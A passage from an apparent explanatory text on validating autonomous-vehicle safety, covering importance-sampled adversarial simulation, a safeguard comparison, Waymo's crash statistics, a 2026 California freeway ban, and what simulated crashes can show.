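Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. Most of the time, the surrounding drivers follow a model built from recordings of ordinary driving. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous. The test should change only a few decisions because their probabilities multiply. If it changed every decision of 20 drivers for several minutes, the weights p/q would differ enormously between runs, and a handful of runs would determine the result.

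Dangerous moments are so rare in recorded driving that an ordinary learning algorithm has little to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They also tested a real automated car on test tracks with simulated traffic around it. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

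An earlier experiment, in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), shows how the correction changes the results. It compares two systems that take over from a driving policy in dangerous situations: an established one that assumes the worst about other drivers, and a new one that is learned. Both supervised a car driven by the Gipps model in a simulation where dangerous events were made more frequent.

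| | Worst-case safeguard | Learned safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance simulated | 7,194 km | 7,217 km |
| Collisions | 66 | 43 |
| Hard braking events | 687 | 28 |
| Estimated collisions per million km of normal driving | 4.1 | 2.4 |

At 4.1 collisions per million kilometres, 66 collisions would take about 16 million km of normal driving. The test produced them in 7,194 km, so it was more than 2,000 times faster. The learned safeguard reduced collisions by 35% in the altered traffic and by 41% after the correction. These figures differ because the safeguards failed in events with different weights. The difference between 66 and 43 collisions is only slightly larger than chance would explain, and the corrected figures are even less certain because unequal weights add variation. The paper gives the worst-case safeguard's rate as 8.2 collisions per thousand kilometres, but 66 collisions in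 7,194 km is 9.2.

Importance sampling makes long tests unnecessary, but it still requires an accurate model of normal driving. If the model assumes one dangerous cut-in every 100,000 km and real drivers make one every 10,000 km, the estimated crash rate in the example is ten times too low, and the simulation would not reveal the error. A model that gives an event zero probability is worse, because no weighting can add that event to the estimate. MOBIL's safety criterion forbids dangerous cut-ins, so an accelerated test built on MOBIL would contain none.

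Later work tries to model crashes as accurately as ordinary driving. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023), Yan, Zou, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network on recorded traffic and added a component that turns a share of dangerous encounters into crashes, tuned so that the simulated crash rate matches the real one. The match shows that the tuning worked, but it is weaker evidence that the simulation would predict crashes at other sites or around an automated vehicle.

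### The record on real roads

The largest body of road evidence comes from Waymo, whose analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026. The cars drove those miles in five metropolitan areas: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The total is roughly the distance needed to show that a fatality rate is no higher than the US average, and it took the cars several years to cover.

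Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and compares this with its own count. It includes crashes that were not its cars' fault.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Implied human drivers | Implied Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |
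| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The result for injury crashes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result for serious injuries rests on about three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. Waymo's figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and 270 million miles is too little to say much about deaths alone, because average US drivers would have had about three in that distance.

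Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers depend on how the human crash rate is calculated. Quartz (2026) describes an earlier release as comparing Waymo with human drivers on identical routes at the same time, but Waymo describes applying an average crash rate for the areas where it operates. That average includes drunk drivers and old cars with weak brakes, so Waymo could have a lower rate without being safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Robotaxis also travel part of the distance empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured in a crash. Counting crashes regardless of fault, however, works against Waymo, because it includes cases where someone ran into a stationary robotaxi.

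Analysts quoted by Quartz also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. An older version of Waymo's page describes the human benchmarks as rates for surface streets, which excludes motorways. The record averages over several years of software, so it doesn't measure the safety of any single version of the driving policy. Still, a reduction of more than 80% in injury crashes is so large that fairly big errors in the benchmark would not erase it, and it is far stronger evidence about crashes on city streets than any simulated traffic could provide.

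### A failure that the simulated traffic leaves out

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" after the cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five operating areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

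Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's November 2026 report on the company's safety figures, so a crash count would have missed the problem even on the road. The problem could not have occurred in simulated car-following traffic. None of the three measurements that Wu and colleagues' ring policies receive could represent a row of cones. SUMO's collision log covers vehicles and pedestrians, so it would not record a car driving into an empty closed lane.

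The police traffic break is a harder case, because a simulation could easily reward the wrong behaviour. A driver who follows MOBIL would treat a patrol car holding back traffic as a slow vehicle with open road ahead of it. If the next lane is free, MOBIL's incentive criterion favours overtaking, and a score based on progress would reward the policy for doing so. Testers can add patrol cars, closed lanes and rules for behaving around them to a simulation, but only if they have thought of each one or learned about it from an incident.

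### What a simulated crash is good for

A simulated crash is most useful as a problem to investigate. The tester can rerun the same seed, watch the moments before the impact and check whether the policy, another driver or a simulator setting caused it. This check matters because, when Li and colleagues separated collisions by fault, most of the crashes in their replayed traffic came from cars that could not react. After changing the policy, developers can rerun the seed to see whether the problem is gone, though the policy may now fail elsewhere.

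Testers can also use simulated crashes to rank two policies if both drive through the same seeds under the same settings. Only the runs in which exactly one policy crashes help to rank them. If policy A crashes in 20 runs that policy B survives, and B crashes in 5 that A survives, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Policy B is then safer among those drivers. Testers should repeat the comparison with other driver models before trusting the ranking more widely, since Peng and colleagues found that the choice of drivers changed which planner scored highest.

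Failing an easy test is much stronger evidence about a policy than passing it. If a policy causes one genuine crash in ten ring runs, or 14.5 km, its true crash rate on that ring is almost certainly higher than one every 280 km. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about one injury crash every 425,000 km. A low-speed bump on a ring is milder than an injury crash, but that difference is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold, so a policy that hits an attentive, predictable driver on a single lane at 17 km/h is not ready for a road.
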